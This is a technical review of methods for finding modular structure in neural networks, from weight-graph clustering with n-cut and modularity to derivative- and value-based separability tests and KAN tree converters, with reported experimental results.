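A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters across an image. Each hidden layer produces a stack of filtered images called channels. Filan and colleagues built a CNN's weight graph by making each channel a node and setting the edge weight between two channels to the sum of the magnitudes in the filter that connects them.

Some networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffled versions, and others had a higher one. Small pruned CNNs trained on MNIST without dropout or a penalty had an n-cut of 10.46, against 10.03 for their shuffled versions. Training with an L2 penalty and no pruning gave 8.05, against 10.25 for the shuffled versions. When VGG, a larger network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout and pruning, its n-cut was well below that of its shuffled versions (6.34 against 7.98). With pruning alone, it was far above (8.13 against 3.60).

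They also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All six had significantly lower n-cuts than their shuffles, but only by 1 to 7 per cent. VGG-16 scored 7.80 against 8.21 for its shuffles, ResNet-50 4.13 against 4.19, and Inception-V3 2.91 against 2.94. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, but its shuffles scored almost as low, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

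### Making networks more clusterable

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of deliberately lowering the n-cut. The first adds the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the training loss, because small eigenvalues mean that the graph divides easily. In small pruned MLPs, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions rose from four in ten to seven in ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

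The second way changes only the starting weights. The researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags. Before training, they multiplied the weights of connections between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6. Pruned MNIST networks that started this way ended with an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, at practically the same accuracy. So even for the same task, an MLP's final wiring depends heavily on its starting weights. A milder version had little effect on CNNs.

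### Recovering a known hierarchy

Clusters with a low n-cut may not match the parts of the task. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) checked for this match on tasks whose parts they knew. Most were Boolean functions, which combine bits with AND, OR and NOT. Some contained sub-functions with separate inputs, and some contained a sub-function whose result was reused in several later steps.

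Ordinary training did not always produce separate groups of weights, even when the task split into independent parts. In one task, two outputs depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and the other two only on inputs 3 and 4. For each input and output, the researchers multiplied the weight magnitudes along every path between them and added up the products. These totals were significantly smaller for unrelated pairs in MLPs with one hidden layer, but not in MLPs with two or three, although all the networks had learned the task perfectly. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to apply four unrelated functions to four inputs. The wiring formed four clusters only when they added noise that grew with each neuron's activity.

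Patil and colleagues therefore prune before they cluster. They estimate how much silencing each hidden neuron would change the error, remove the least important neurons and retrain. When accuracy no longer recovers, they go back a step and remove fewer at a time, until they cannot remove even one more neuron. They then remove the weakest connections in the same way. Pruning neurons first matters because, when they pruned connections alone, every neuron lost some of its connections, and the networks failed to isolate a densely connected sub-function that later layers reused.

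One method finds modules in a pruned network by listing which later neurons each neuron can reach, then grouping neurons in the same layer that have similar lists. It chooses the number of groups using a modified version of the modularity measure Q. It then merges groups in adjacent layers if the share of connections running between them meets a threshold of 90 per cent for Boolean tasks or 60 per cent for digits.

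On a task with two MNIST digits side by side and a separate set of outputs for each, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 networks. A harder task applied three Boolean functions to the binary codes of two digits. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found the two input modules reliably only in deeper networks and mostly grouped the middle layers together. On Boolean tasks, it did worse when the network had fewer layers than the hierarchy, when sub-functions shared inputs, and when later steps rarely reused a sub-function.

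Many of the unsuccessful networks contained a different hierarchy that computes the same function with more connections. These failures are not really errors, because a Boolean function does not always have a single "true" structure to recover. The success rates also depend on tuning. For a reused sub-function in networks with two hidden layers, changing the learning rate and batch size raised the number of successes from zero to four out of four networks. The researchers chose their settings on the same four basic Boolean tasks they used to validate the method.

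*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) makes a similar comparison for networks that learn which connections to have. It groups neurons within each layer, links two groups when more than half of the possible connections between them are active, and counts how many links match the known computation. The known intermediate results help to match the groups, so the score measures agreement with a given answer, not whether the method can discover the structure unaided.

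### Rescaling a neuron changes the graph but not the function

A more basic weakness of the weight graph is that scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor changes the graph but not the function the network computes. The connection cost has the same weakness.

The effect on the n-cut can be large. In a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with all eight weights equal to 1, the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1.0. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, and doing the reverse for the second, groups the first neuron tightly with the inputs and the second with the outputs. The n-cut falls to 0.02, although the computation is no more modular than before.

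Shuffling does not remove this problem, because it scatters one neuron's enlarged weights across the whole layer and so does not preserve each neuron's total strength. A network with a few very strong neurons can therefore differ from its shuffles even if it has no real groups. The chance model behind Q does preserve each neuron's total strength, but it does not preserve the layers, as shuffling does.

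When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have small eigenvalues, they recognized that training could lower the eigenvalues just by rescaling the weights. To prevent this, after every training step they rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a fixed overall size and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. They define the weight graph for ordinary MLPs using the raw weights.

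More recent methods build the correction in. Qian and colleagues divide each neuron's incoming weights by their overall size and then group neurons in a layer that draw on similar sources. This cancels a neuron's own rescaling, but in deeper layers the result still depends on the scale of the neurons one layer earlier. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, built a weight graph for language models, whose components exchange information by adding vectors to a shared stream and reading from it. If the matrix W describes what one component writes and R what another reads, the strength of their connection is

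C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. Rescaling either matrix leaves C unchanged. The average of C² for randomly oriented components is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream, so Wang can test every connection against chance without shuffling. Between 70 and 89 per cent of the pairs of attention heads (the components that move information between words) were far from that chance level, some above it and some below.

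### Signs, data and the number of clusters

In the rotated copying network, x₂ reaches y₁ through both hidden neurons, but one path contributes +½ and the other −½, so they cancel. A graph of weight magnitudes includes both paths but doesn't show that they cancel. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of Q that keeps the signs and directions of connections. This Q increases when groups contain more positive weight than expected by chance and decreases when they contain more negative weight than expected by chance. It distinguishes excitation from inhibition, but it scores each connection separately, so it can't show that two paths cancel.

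The graph also leaves out the data, so a strong weight from a pixel that is blank in every image counts as much as an equally strong one from the middle of a digit. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead ignore the connections between neurons. They estimate which neurons influence the next word in each of ten million prompts, and link two neurons if they are influential together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Clusters in that graph reflect how the model behaves on those prompts, so different prompts could produce different clusters.

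Finally, researchers have to choose the number of clusters, k. Filan and colleagues got similar results for pruned MLPs with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with two clusters, none of their 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The n-cuts were only about 0.3 for both the networks and their shuffles. A cut between the front and back layers would give values this low, and if that is how the networks were divided, the two clusters would tell us nothing about groups within the layers.

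Qian and colleagues choose the number of clusters, k, by sorting the eigenvalues and looking for the largest gap. Four separate modules, for example, give four eigenvalues near 0, with the rest near 1. *Leveraging Dale's Principle* tries every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest score. Shilov and colleagues run their algorithm at six levels of detail and keep the clusters from all of them, because each level reveals some groups that don't appear at the others.

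## How can modules be detected from inputs and outputs alone?

Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change a network's n-cut without changing the function the network computes. Tests that depend only on that function avoid this problem. The four tests for decomposability in *KAN 2.0* use only outputs and their derivatives, so they work on a KAN, an MLP or a formula typed into Python.

The approach comes from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of data. Udrescu and Tegmark (*AI Feynman*, 2019) looked for separable functions because one formula with six inputs is much harder to find than two formulas with three inputs each. A data table rarely contains the exact points a test needs, so they trained a network on the table and ran the tests on the network. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) added tests based on derivatives, and *KAN 2.0* adapted most of its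 definitions from that paper.

### Sums and products

Let fᵢ be the rate at which f changes when only the input xᵢ changes, and let fᵢⱼ be the rate at which fᵢ changes when only xⱼ changes. If the mixed derivative f₁₂ is zero everywhere, the effect of x₁ on f does not depend on x₂.

Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, a and b, and the function is a sum:

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

Differentiating f with respect to an input xᵢ from group a removes h and leaves gᵢ(a). Since gᵢ(a) doesn't depend on group b, differentiating again with respect to an input xⱼ from group b gives fᵢⱼ = 0. Additive separability therefore makes every mixed derivative between the groups zero.

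The reverse also holds if the inputs can vary freely within a box. Take one input in each group and add up (integrate) the mixed derivative over the rectangle with opposite corners (a₀, b₀) and (a, b). The result is

f(a, b) − f(a, b₀) − f(a₀, b) + f(a₀, b₀)

If the mixed derivative is zero, this expression is also zero, so f(a, b) is the sum of f(a, b₀), which depends only on a, and f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀), which depends only on b.

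The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. For an additively separable function, it has non-zero blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, provided that each group's inputs are next to each other in the list. *Interprebility 5*, a tutorial for the pykan library, tests x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ at 100 random points. The printed table has entries of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.34 for the three pairs and zeros everywhere else, and the code returns the three pairs as groups. (The true mixed derivative within each pair is 1. The code apparently multiplies it by the spread of both inputs, about 0.58 each.)

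A product becomes a sum when you take logarithms. If f = g(a) × h(b), then log|f| = log|g(a)| + log|h(b)|, so the test for multiplicative separability looks for zeros in the mixed derivatives of log|f|. Written out, such a derivative is

(f fᵢⱼ − fᵢ fⱼ) / f²

The expression becomes unstable where f is close to zero. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) calculate it from f and its derivatives, without taking a logarithm, and leave out points where |f| is small.

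### A sum inside another function

The distance from the origin, f = √(x₁² + x₂²), fails both tests. At the point (1, 1), the mixed derivative of f is −x₁x₂/f³ = −0.35, and the mixed derivative of log f is −2x₁x₂/f⁴ = −0.5. Yet the formula is just a sum, x₁² + x₂², inside a square root. *KAN 2.0* uses the term generalized separability for functions of this form:

f(a, b) = F(g(a) + h(b))

By the chain rule, fᵢ = F′ × gᵢ(a) and fⱼ = F′ × hⱼ(b), where F′ is the slope of F at the same point in both cases. Dividing one by the other cancels F′:

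fᵢ / fⱼ = gᵢ(a) / hⱼ(b)

The ratio is the product of a function of a and a function of b, so it passes the test for multiplicative separability, whatever F is. For the distance, f₁ = x₁/f and f₂ = x₂/f, so the ratio is x₁/x₂. The mixed derivative of log|x₁/x₂| = log|x₁| − log|x₂| is zero.

Udrescu and colleagues also use the ratio to recover the inner functions g and h. In this example, g′ must be proportional to x₁ and h′ to x₂, and integrating them gives x₁² and x₂², up to constants. If this method fails, they train a second network with the form F(g + h) built in. Their test covers only functions of two inputs, while the version in *KAN 2.0* covers groups of inputs of any size.

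The test requires third derivatives of f because it takes second derivatives of a ratio that contains first derivatives. In a KAN with cubic splines, the third derivative of each curve jumps wherever two segments meet.

Adding a constant can also hide a product. The function 1 + x₁x₂ fails the multiplicative test because f f₁₂ − f₁ f₂ equals 1 everywhere, but its ratio, x₂/x₁, passes the generalized test. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression*, recover the constant from the function's values at the corners of a rectangle. Their formula simplifies to

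c = (f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂f₂₁) / (f₁₁ + f₂₂ − f₁₂ − f₂₁)

where the subscripts here number the corners instead of marking derivatives. If x₁ and x₂ each take the values 1 and 2, the four values of 1 + x₁x₂ are 2, 3, 3 and 5, and c = (10 − 9)/(7 − 6) = 1.

The ratio test cannot distinguish F(g + h) from F(g × h). Deng and colleagues describe this as a source of false positives, but it matters less for finding modules than for finding formulas. Where g and h are positive, g × h = exp(log g + log h), so a product inside F can be rewritten as a sum inside a different outer function, with the inputs grouped the same way. The pykan tutorial treats the two forms as equivalent. In its example, the sine of (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄)(x₅ + x₆) fails the multiplicative test and passes the generalized one.

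### One quantity in place of several inputs

With the inputs in two groups, generalized symmetry has the form

f(a, b) = g(h(a), b)

The gradient of f with respect to a is the list of its derivatives with respect to the inputs in that group, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. By the chain rule, it equals the gradient of h multiplied by a single number, the derivative of g with respect to its first argument. Changing b can change that number, which can lengthen, shorten or reverse the gradient but keeps it along the same line. The test is therefore whether the gradient's direction, ignoring its sign, is independent of b.

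A contour map also shows this symmetry. With b fixed, each contour joins the values of the inputs in a that give the same value of f. If f has the symmetry, changing b can change the value of f on each contour but doesn't move the contours.

For example, let f = uz + u², where u = x₁ + x₂. The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are both z + 2u, so the gradient in these two inputs lies along the diagonal for every value of z, and the function passes the symmetry test for the group (x₁, x₂). It fails the test for generalized separability between that group and z, because the ratio of the derivatives with respect to x₁ and z is (z + 2u)/u = 2 + z/u, which is not a product of a function of u and a function of z.

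The test is uninformative for a group of one input, which has only one possible line, and for a group of all the inputs, which leaves no others to vary. The distance function with two inputs has only these two kinds of group, so it passes trivially.

To run the test on a network, Udrescu and colleagues start at a data point, keep its values for group a, and replace the other inputs with values from other data points. They calculate the gradient direction v each time and average the matrices vvᵀ, which are the same for v and −v. Their score is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of this average. They call it the smallest eigenvalue in their text, but their formula uses the largest. The score is 0 if all the gradients lie on one line, and it can reach 0.5 for a group of two inputs. They score every group of up to three inputs and choose the one with the lowest median score.

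A user who has a guess for h can check it by comparing its gradient with the gradient of f. The pykan tutorial does this for x₁√(1 + (x₂/x₃)²). The two gradients almost line up (a cosine above 0.9) at every data point when the guess is x₂/x₃, but at only 20 per cent of the points when it is x₂x₃.

Testing for generalized symmetry can find modules that splitting a formula into sums and products would miss. When Udrescu and colleagues tested the formula for combining four velocities in special relativity, their program found that the result depends on the first two velocities only through (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂), with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. This is the formula for combining two velocities, so the module's output is itself a physically meaningful quantity. The full program solved all 12 of their new equations with modular structure, while the original AI Feynman solved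 five.

### Why each class contains the one before

Every separable function has generalized separability. For a sum, F can return its input unchanged. For a positive product, F is the exponential function, applied to log g + log h. For a negative product, F is minus the exponential. Every function with generalized separability also has generalized symmetry, since F(g(a) + h(b)) depends on a only through g(a).

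The reverse is false in both cases. The distance function has generalized separability but is neither a sum nor a product of functions of x₁ and x₂, and uz + u² has generalized symmetry but not generalized separability. An investigator can therefore test for generalized symmetry first and try the stricter tests only on groups that pass. *KAN 2.0* applies the tests repeatedly in this way to build a tree of modules.

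### A test that needs only values

Udrescu and Tegmark tested separability without derivatives. They fixed reference values a₀ and b₀ and checked whether

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)

If a function f(a, b) is additively separable, its value at one corner of a rectangle of inputs equals f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀), where the three terms are its values at the other corners. For the distance function √(a² + b²) with a₀ = b₀ = 1, this predicts 2.24 + 2.24 − 1.41 ≈ 3.06 at (2, 2), but the true value is 2.83, so the function is not additively separable. If f is instead a product of a function of a and a function of b, the predicted value is f(a, b₀) × f(a₀, b) / f(a₀, b₀). This gives 3.54, so the distance function is not such a product either.

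The corners (a, b₀) and (a₀, b) are usually missing from the data, so the method needs a network to estimate them. If the inputs are strongly correlated, these corners may be far from any training example, and the network's estimates there can be poor.

Deng and colleagues extend the test to groups that share inputs, such as f = g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₂, x₃). The Hessian doesn't split into separate blocks, because x₂ interacts with both of the other inputs. Holding x₂ fixed and forming the rectangle from x₁ and x₃ still shows that those two don't interact. Without shared inputs, g and h are unique up to a constant, but here any function of x₂ can move from g to h without changing f.

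When the groups are unknown, the derivative test has an advantage over trying every division of the inputs, which is what Udrescu and Tegmark did. There are 511 ways to divide ten inputs into two groups, but one Hessian contains the mixed derivatives for all 45 pairs of inputs, so this single table shows the groups.

### Value-based tests in KAN-SR

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, combined the value-based test with KANs. Their program first trains a small ordinary network to interpolate the data, then tests that network instead of a KAN. The program sets the reference values a₀ and b₀ to the means of the inputs. It treats the function as separable if the average mismatch is less than ten times the network's validation error (its error on data held back from training), the same factor Udrescu and Tegmark used.

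The program also looks for four symmetries. For example, if adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ leaves the output unchanged, the function depends on them only through their difference. Similar checks detect dependence on a sum, product or ratio. Udrescu and Tegmark set the threshold for these symmetries at seven times the validation error. The program tries symmetries before separability because a symmetry lets it combine two inputs into one and keep the original outputs. Splitting a function requires new target values from the network, which contain the network's errors.

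After simplifying the problem, the program fits single-layer KANs to the pieces and matches their curves to a library of known functions. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez measured how often it recovered the exact formula on a benchmark of physics equations. PySR, a program that evolves formulas by mutation and recombination, was the best rival or tied for best on all but the medium and hard problems with irrelevant inputs. The table gives its results on the problems without irrelevant inputs.

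| Difficulty | KAN-SR | PySR | AI Feynman | KAN-SR with irrelevant inputs | KAN-SR with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Hard | 12.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |

These rates measure the whole program, so they don't show how often the separability test was right. AI Feynman uses the same kind of test and did much worse, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the other parts, such as the KANs and the function library.

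### Small ripples can ruin the derivatives

The main weakness of the derivative tests is that training fits a network to the values of a function, not to its derivatives. *KAN 2.0* illustrates this with a small, fast ripple, ε sin(x/ε). As ε shrinks, the ripple's height goes to zero, but its second derivative grows without limit.

A ripple in one input is harmless to the additive test, however. The term ε sin(x₁/ε) doesn't contain x₂, so it adds nothing to the mixed derivative f₁₂. The damaging case is a ripple that involves inputs from both groups:

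ε sin((x₁ + x₂)/ε)

This changes f by at most ε but changes the mixed derivative f₁₂ by up to 1/ε. If ε = 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.01, while the mixed derivative can change by 100. A network that fits x₁² + x₂² almost perfectly could therefore fail the additive test badly.

Even a ripple in only one input can disrupt the other derivative tests. The slope of ε sin(x₁/ε) reaches 1 however small ε is. That slope enters the multiplicative test through the product f₁ × f₂ and can change the gradient's direction in the symmetry test.

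The ripple affects the value-based test for sums much less. The test combines four values of f, each wrong by at most ε, so the ripple changes the result by at most 4ε, or 0.04 in this example. The mismatch equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle, and the ripple's large positive and negative contributions to that integral mostly cancel. The usual threshold allows for this error, since it is ten times the ripple's root-mean-square size of about 0.7ε, or 7ε. The test for products is less safe because dividing by f(a₀, b₀) magnifies errors when that value is close to zero.

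Because of this tolerance, the value-based test can miss weak interactions. Udrescu and Tegmark's networks had validation errors between 0.001 and 0.00001 of the typical size of the output. With a threshold of ten times the error, the test could miss an interaction that changes the output by less than 1 per cent in the least accurate of these networks.

Software can calculate a network's derivatives almost exactly, so a mixed ripple is a real feature of the function the network computes. It is an error only as a description of the process that produced the data. But someone studying the network usually wants to know whether its function separates to a good approximation, and measuring the mismatch in the output tests this more directly than finding a large derivative.

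### How accurate are the derivatives in practice?

*KAN 2.0* considers extreme ripples unlikely in practice, but warns that the results of its tests can depend on the random seed and the threshold. Udrescu and colleagues advise against using ReLU for derivative-based tests. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so all its second derivatives are zero except at the joins between pieces, where they don't exist. The additive test would therefore pass any ReLU network, whatever it had learned.

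Even smooth networks can have poor derivatives. In *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary MLPs with their own design, NestyNet, on 120 physics equations. The MLPs had two hidden layers of 64 smooth neurons and trained on 15,000 points for each equation. NestyNet adds up smooth ramp-shaped functions and trains with a method that uses the curvature of the error. Its median improvement over the MLPs was a factor of 2,100 for values and 780 for second derivatives. Training the MLPs further with a better optimizer reduced these factors to 540 and 250.

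Even NestyNet's errors grew with the order of the derivative. On one equation with three inputs, its relative error was 0.04 per cent for values, 0.31 per cent for first derivatives and 1.1 per cent for second derivatives. Ibata and colleagues consider the test for zero mixed derivatives unreliable once the Hessian has errors of about 10 per cent. They report that standard networks produced both false positives and false negatives. Their program used NestyNet's derivatives and an extensive search for formulas to recover all 120 equations exactly from noiseless data.

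Noise causes a similar problem when an investigator estimates derivatives from nearby values. The estimate of the mixed derivative is a difference of four values divided by the area of a small rectangle. If each side is 0.002 long, an error of 0.00001 in each value can change the estimate by 10. Deng and colleagues added random noise to the values of known formulas and counted how many their method could not split. Failures rose from 23 without noise to 37 with noise of up to 10⁻⁷ and 113 with noise of up to 10⁻⁵. Under the older AI Feynman rules, they rose from 41 to 52 and then 141.

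Deng and colleagues argue that noise is unlikely to create false modules, because a test must hold across the whole range of the data and random errors rarely cancel everywhere. This is plausible for independent noise, but a network's errors are not independent from point to point. A network that has failed to learn a weak interaction will look separable everywhere.

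## What trees do these tests recover from trained KANs and MLPs?

Each derivative test checks one group of inputs, or one way of dividing the inputs, at a time. *KAN 2.0* (2024) introduced a tree converter that runs the tests on many groups and draws the result as a tree. The inputs are at the bottom, the output is at the top, and the groups that pass are in between. The converter accepts a formula, a KAN or an MLP.

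### Building a tree

The procedure has three steps:

1. Test groups of inputs for generalized symmetry, from pairs up to the full set of n inputs.
2. Nest the smaller groups that pass inside the larger ones.
3. Label each group with the strictest property that its parts satisfy.

The main example in *KAN 2.0* has eight inputs:

f = ((x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²)² + ((x₅² + x₆²)² + (x₇² + x₈²)²)²

Let u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₃² + x₄². The derivatives of f with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 8x₁u(u² + v²) and 8x₂u(u² + v²). Their ratio is x₁/x₂, which doesn't depend on any other input, so this pair passes. The ratio for x₁ and x₃ is x₁u/(x₃v), which changes with x₂ and x₄, so that pair fails. The first four inputs pass as a group because their derivatives are x₁u, x₂u, x₃v and x₄v, all multiplied by 8(u² + v²), and the direction of this gradient doesn't depend on the last four inputs.

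Apart from the full set, which passes automatically, exactly six groups pass: the four pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄), (x₅, x₆) and (x₇, x₈), and the two groups of four that contain them. (*KAN 2.0* gives the size of the larger groups as k = 2, a misprint for k = 4.) The tree joins the inputs into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and the two groups of four into the output, where they are added.

The pykan code tests for plain sums and products only at the top of the tree. A lower group affects f only through some intermediate quantity h, and a network could compute exp(h) instead and take the logarithm later, which would turn a sum into a product without changing f. The distinction between sums and products is therefore meaningless for lower groups, so the code tests them only for generalized separability.

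Eight inputs can form 247 groups of two or more (2⁸ − 8 − 1). Twenty inputs can form more than a million, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can form about 10²³⁶. The code avoids testing every group by building groups greedily. It starts with the first input, tries adding each of the others in turn, and keeps every addition that passes the test. It does the same with the leftover inputs, then treats the finished groups as single inputs and repeats the process. The eight-input example takes 21 tests this way.

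The shortcut can miss a module. Consider

f = x₄(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

This function depends on its first three inputs only through the bracket, so the group of three has generalized symmetry. But no pair of inputs passes the symmetry test. For x₁ and x₂, for example, the ratio of the derivatives is (x₂ + x₃)/(x₁ + x₃), which changes with x₃. The greedy search can only find a group of three after finding a pair, so it stops and attaches all four inputs directly to the output. Testing all 11 possible groups would have found the module.

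### How the trees change during training

The converter returns the correct trees when given exact formulas. A trained network only approximates the formula it was trained on, so *KAN 2.0* trained a KAN and an MLP on each of two formulas and drew their trees at several stages of training.

The first formula was (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², whose correct tree pairs x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then adds the two pairs. The KAN and the MLP both gained structure step by step until their trees were correct, but their intermediate trees differed.

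The second was sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²). In the correct tree, x₂ and x₃ form a group, and the output is a function of x₁ multiplied by a function of that group. Early in training, both networks instead looked like a product of three one-input functions, which is more structure than the formula has. For such a product, the mixed derivative of log|f| with respect to x₂ and x₃ would be zero, but here it is 2x₂x₃/(x₂² + x₃²)², or 0.5 when both inputs are 1. As the error fell, both trees changed to the correct one, though the KAN passed through an intermediate tree that the MLP did not.

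A partly trained network can therefore have a tree with too little structure or too much. Too much is more misleading, because a very simple tree can be mistaken for a real finding. Anyone who had stopped the second experiment early would have wrongly concluded that x₂ and x₃ contribute independent factors.

These histories show that both kinds of network *can* end up with the right tree, and *KAN 2.0* concludes no more than that. They cover two formulas with at most four inputs and don't include a success rate over repeated runs. The extra intermediate tree in the KAN could be due to chance in a single run.

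### Seeds and thresholds

*KAN 2.0* warns that the trees can depend on the tests' thresholds and on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights.

The inputs a trained KAN uses can depend on its random seed. In an example with the formula for relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), the researchers gave a KAN two extra inputs, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), so that the answer was simply m₀γ. With one seed, the KAN used only m₀ and γ, and its loss was about 10⁻⁶. With another, it also used β, and its loss was about 10⁻⁴. β can partly replace γ because γ is close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds. To decide which of the two to drop, the researchers took a KAN that used both, removed one of the connections and retrained, then went back and removed the other instead. The test error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ without γ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ without β, so β was the input to drop.

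Sometimes different seeds give different structures that are all correct. In another experiment, KANs had to find any quantity that stays constant while an object oscillates in two dimensions. One seed led to the energy of the horizontal motion, another to the energy of the vertical motion, and a third to the angular momentum. The first two quantities depend on two inputs each and the third depends on all four, so their trees differ.

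Another problem is that the default threshold for separability depends on how a user runs the test. *src.environment.problem.SOO.COCO_BBOB.kan.hypothesis*, a manual page for the copy of the pykan code in the MetaBox software library, lists a threshold of 0.1 when the user draws a tree but 0.01 when the user runs the test alone. A function with a score of 0.05 would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

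The additive test in pykan also depends on the units of the output. For example, when both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ fails the test with a score of 0.33. The code gets this score by multiplying the mixed derivative, which is 1, by the standard deviation of each input, about 0.58. Converting the output from millimetres to centimetres lowers the score to 0.033, and the top of the tree changes from generalized separability to a plain sum. Rescaling every output to the same spread before testing would prevent this. The other tests don't have this problem because a constant factor cancels out of them.

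Both plain separability tests also take the median score over the data points, so they ignore any interaction that is absent from more than half of the data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₁ and x₂ interact only when x₁ is above 0.5, which is true for a quarter of the points. The median score is then zero, so the function passes as a sum however strong the interaction is. The tests could therefore miss interactions in networks that handle unusual inputs differently.

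### From a tree to a formula

*KAN 2.0* uses the tree to help recover the formula qvB/m, the acceleration of a particle with charge q and mass m that crosses a magnetic field B at speed v. The researchers first trained a large KAN until it fitted the data reasonably well. Its tree showed multiplicative separability, so they built this structure into a second KAN, using a pykan command that deletes the connections between groups of inputs. After training the second KAN, they matched its curves to known functions and read off the formula.

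The tree doesn't show whether the first KAN mixed all four inputs in its hidden layer. The second KAN keeps the groups apart by design, so the procedure builds a module found in the function into the wiring of a new network.

Retraining also checks the tree. If the first KAN looked separable only because it had missed an interaction, the second could not fit that interaction, and its error would stay high. In the example with sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), a KAN restricted to a product of three one-input functions would have had a high error, showing that the early tree was wrong.

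### Do newer KANs recover structure more reliably?

Work from 2025 and 2026 has produced smaller KANs with more readable curves. Most of these experiments did not measure whether the modules were correct, so it is harder to say whether that has improved too.

The clearest case is in *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). A KAN with two inputs and five hidden nodes learned a formula. Pruning left one hidden node and reduced the number of parameters from 195 to 51, and after retraining the error was lower than before. Replacing the remaining curves with symbolic functions then recovered the formula exactly. A KAN with one hidden node can only compute F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)), so its wiring guarantees generalized separability and no derivative test is needed. The example covers only one formula with two inputs.

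Pruning connections does not always recover a formula's structure. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained KANs on sin(x + y²) with a learned on/off gate on every connection and a penalty for each gate left on. An ordinary KAN with more layers than it needed fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a part of the formula. With gates, the first layer's curves resembled x and y², but the sine was still spread over two later layers. Training also had to select the network's depth, for example by giving every layer an output and learning which one to use.

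On ten standard test formulas, KANs trained with gates alone were smaller than ordinary KANs but had larger errors. KANs trained with both gates and a choice of depth were generally smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. On the Ikeda map, a chaotic model of light in an optical cavity, such a KAN needed 16 connections instead of 48 and lost no accuracy. For predicting the strength of concrete, a version with extra connections between layers needed 64 connections instead of 351. But the gates reduced accuracy on a chaotic model of an ecosystem. Bagrow and Bongard also report that their methods can still be sensitive to the seed and starting values.

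Bagrow and Bongard (2026) also tried to make the curves themselves easier to recognize. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* introduced S2KAN, in which each connection can use familiar functions, such as sines and logarithms, or a flexible spline. They measured *symbolic fidelity*, the share of a KAN's active curves that a short formula can closely approximate. On sin(x)/x, an ordinary KAN with a multiplication node was accurate but had a fidelity of 0 per cent, while S2KAN split the function into sin(x) and 1/x and scored 100 per cent. A tree could not distinguish these networks, because the function has only one input and so there are no inputs to group.

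They then compared the networks on four real datasets. The table gives medians over 30 training runs. R² is the share of the variation in the test data that the network predicts. The last two columns give fidelity under a strict rule (one term and an error of at most 1 per cent of the curve's spread) and a lenient one (three terms and 10 per cent).

| Dataset | Network | R² | Curves switched on | Fidelity, strict | Fidelity, lenient |
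|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | KAN | 0.911 | 30 | 10.5% | 59.6% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 26 | 22.4% | 91.3% |
| Concrete strength | KAN | 0.915 | 448 | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 61 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Power plant output | KAN | 0.932 | 25 | 0.0% | 74.5% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 16 | 35.5% | 92.9% |
| Superconductor temperature | KAN | 0.696 | 30 | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 16 | 19.4% | 65.9% |

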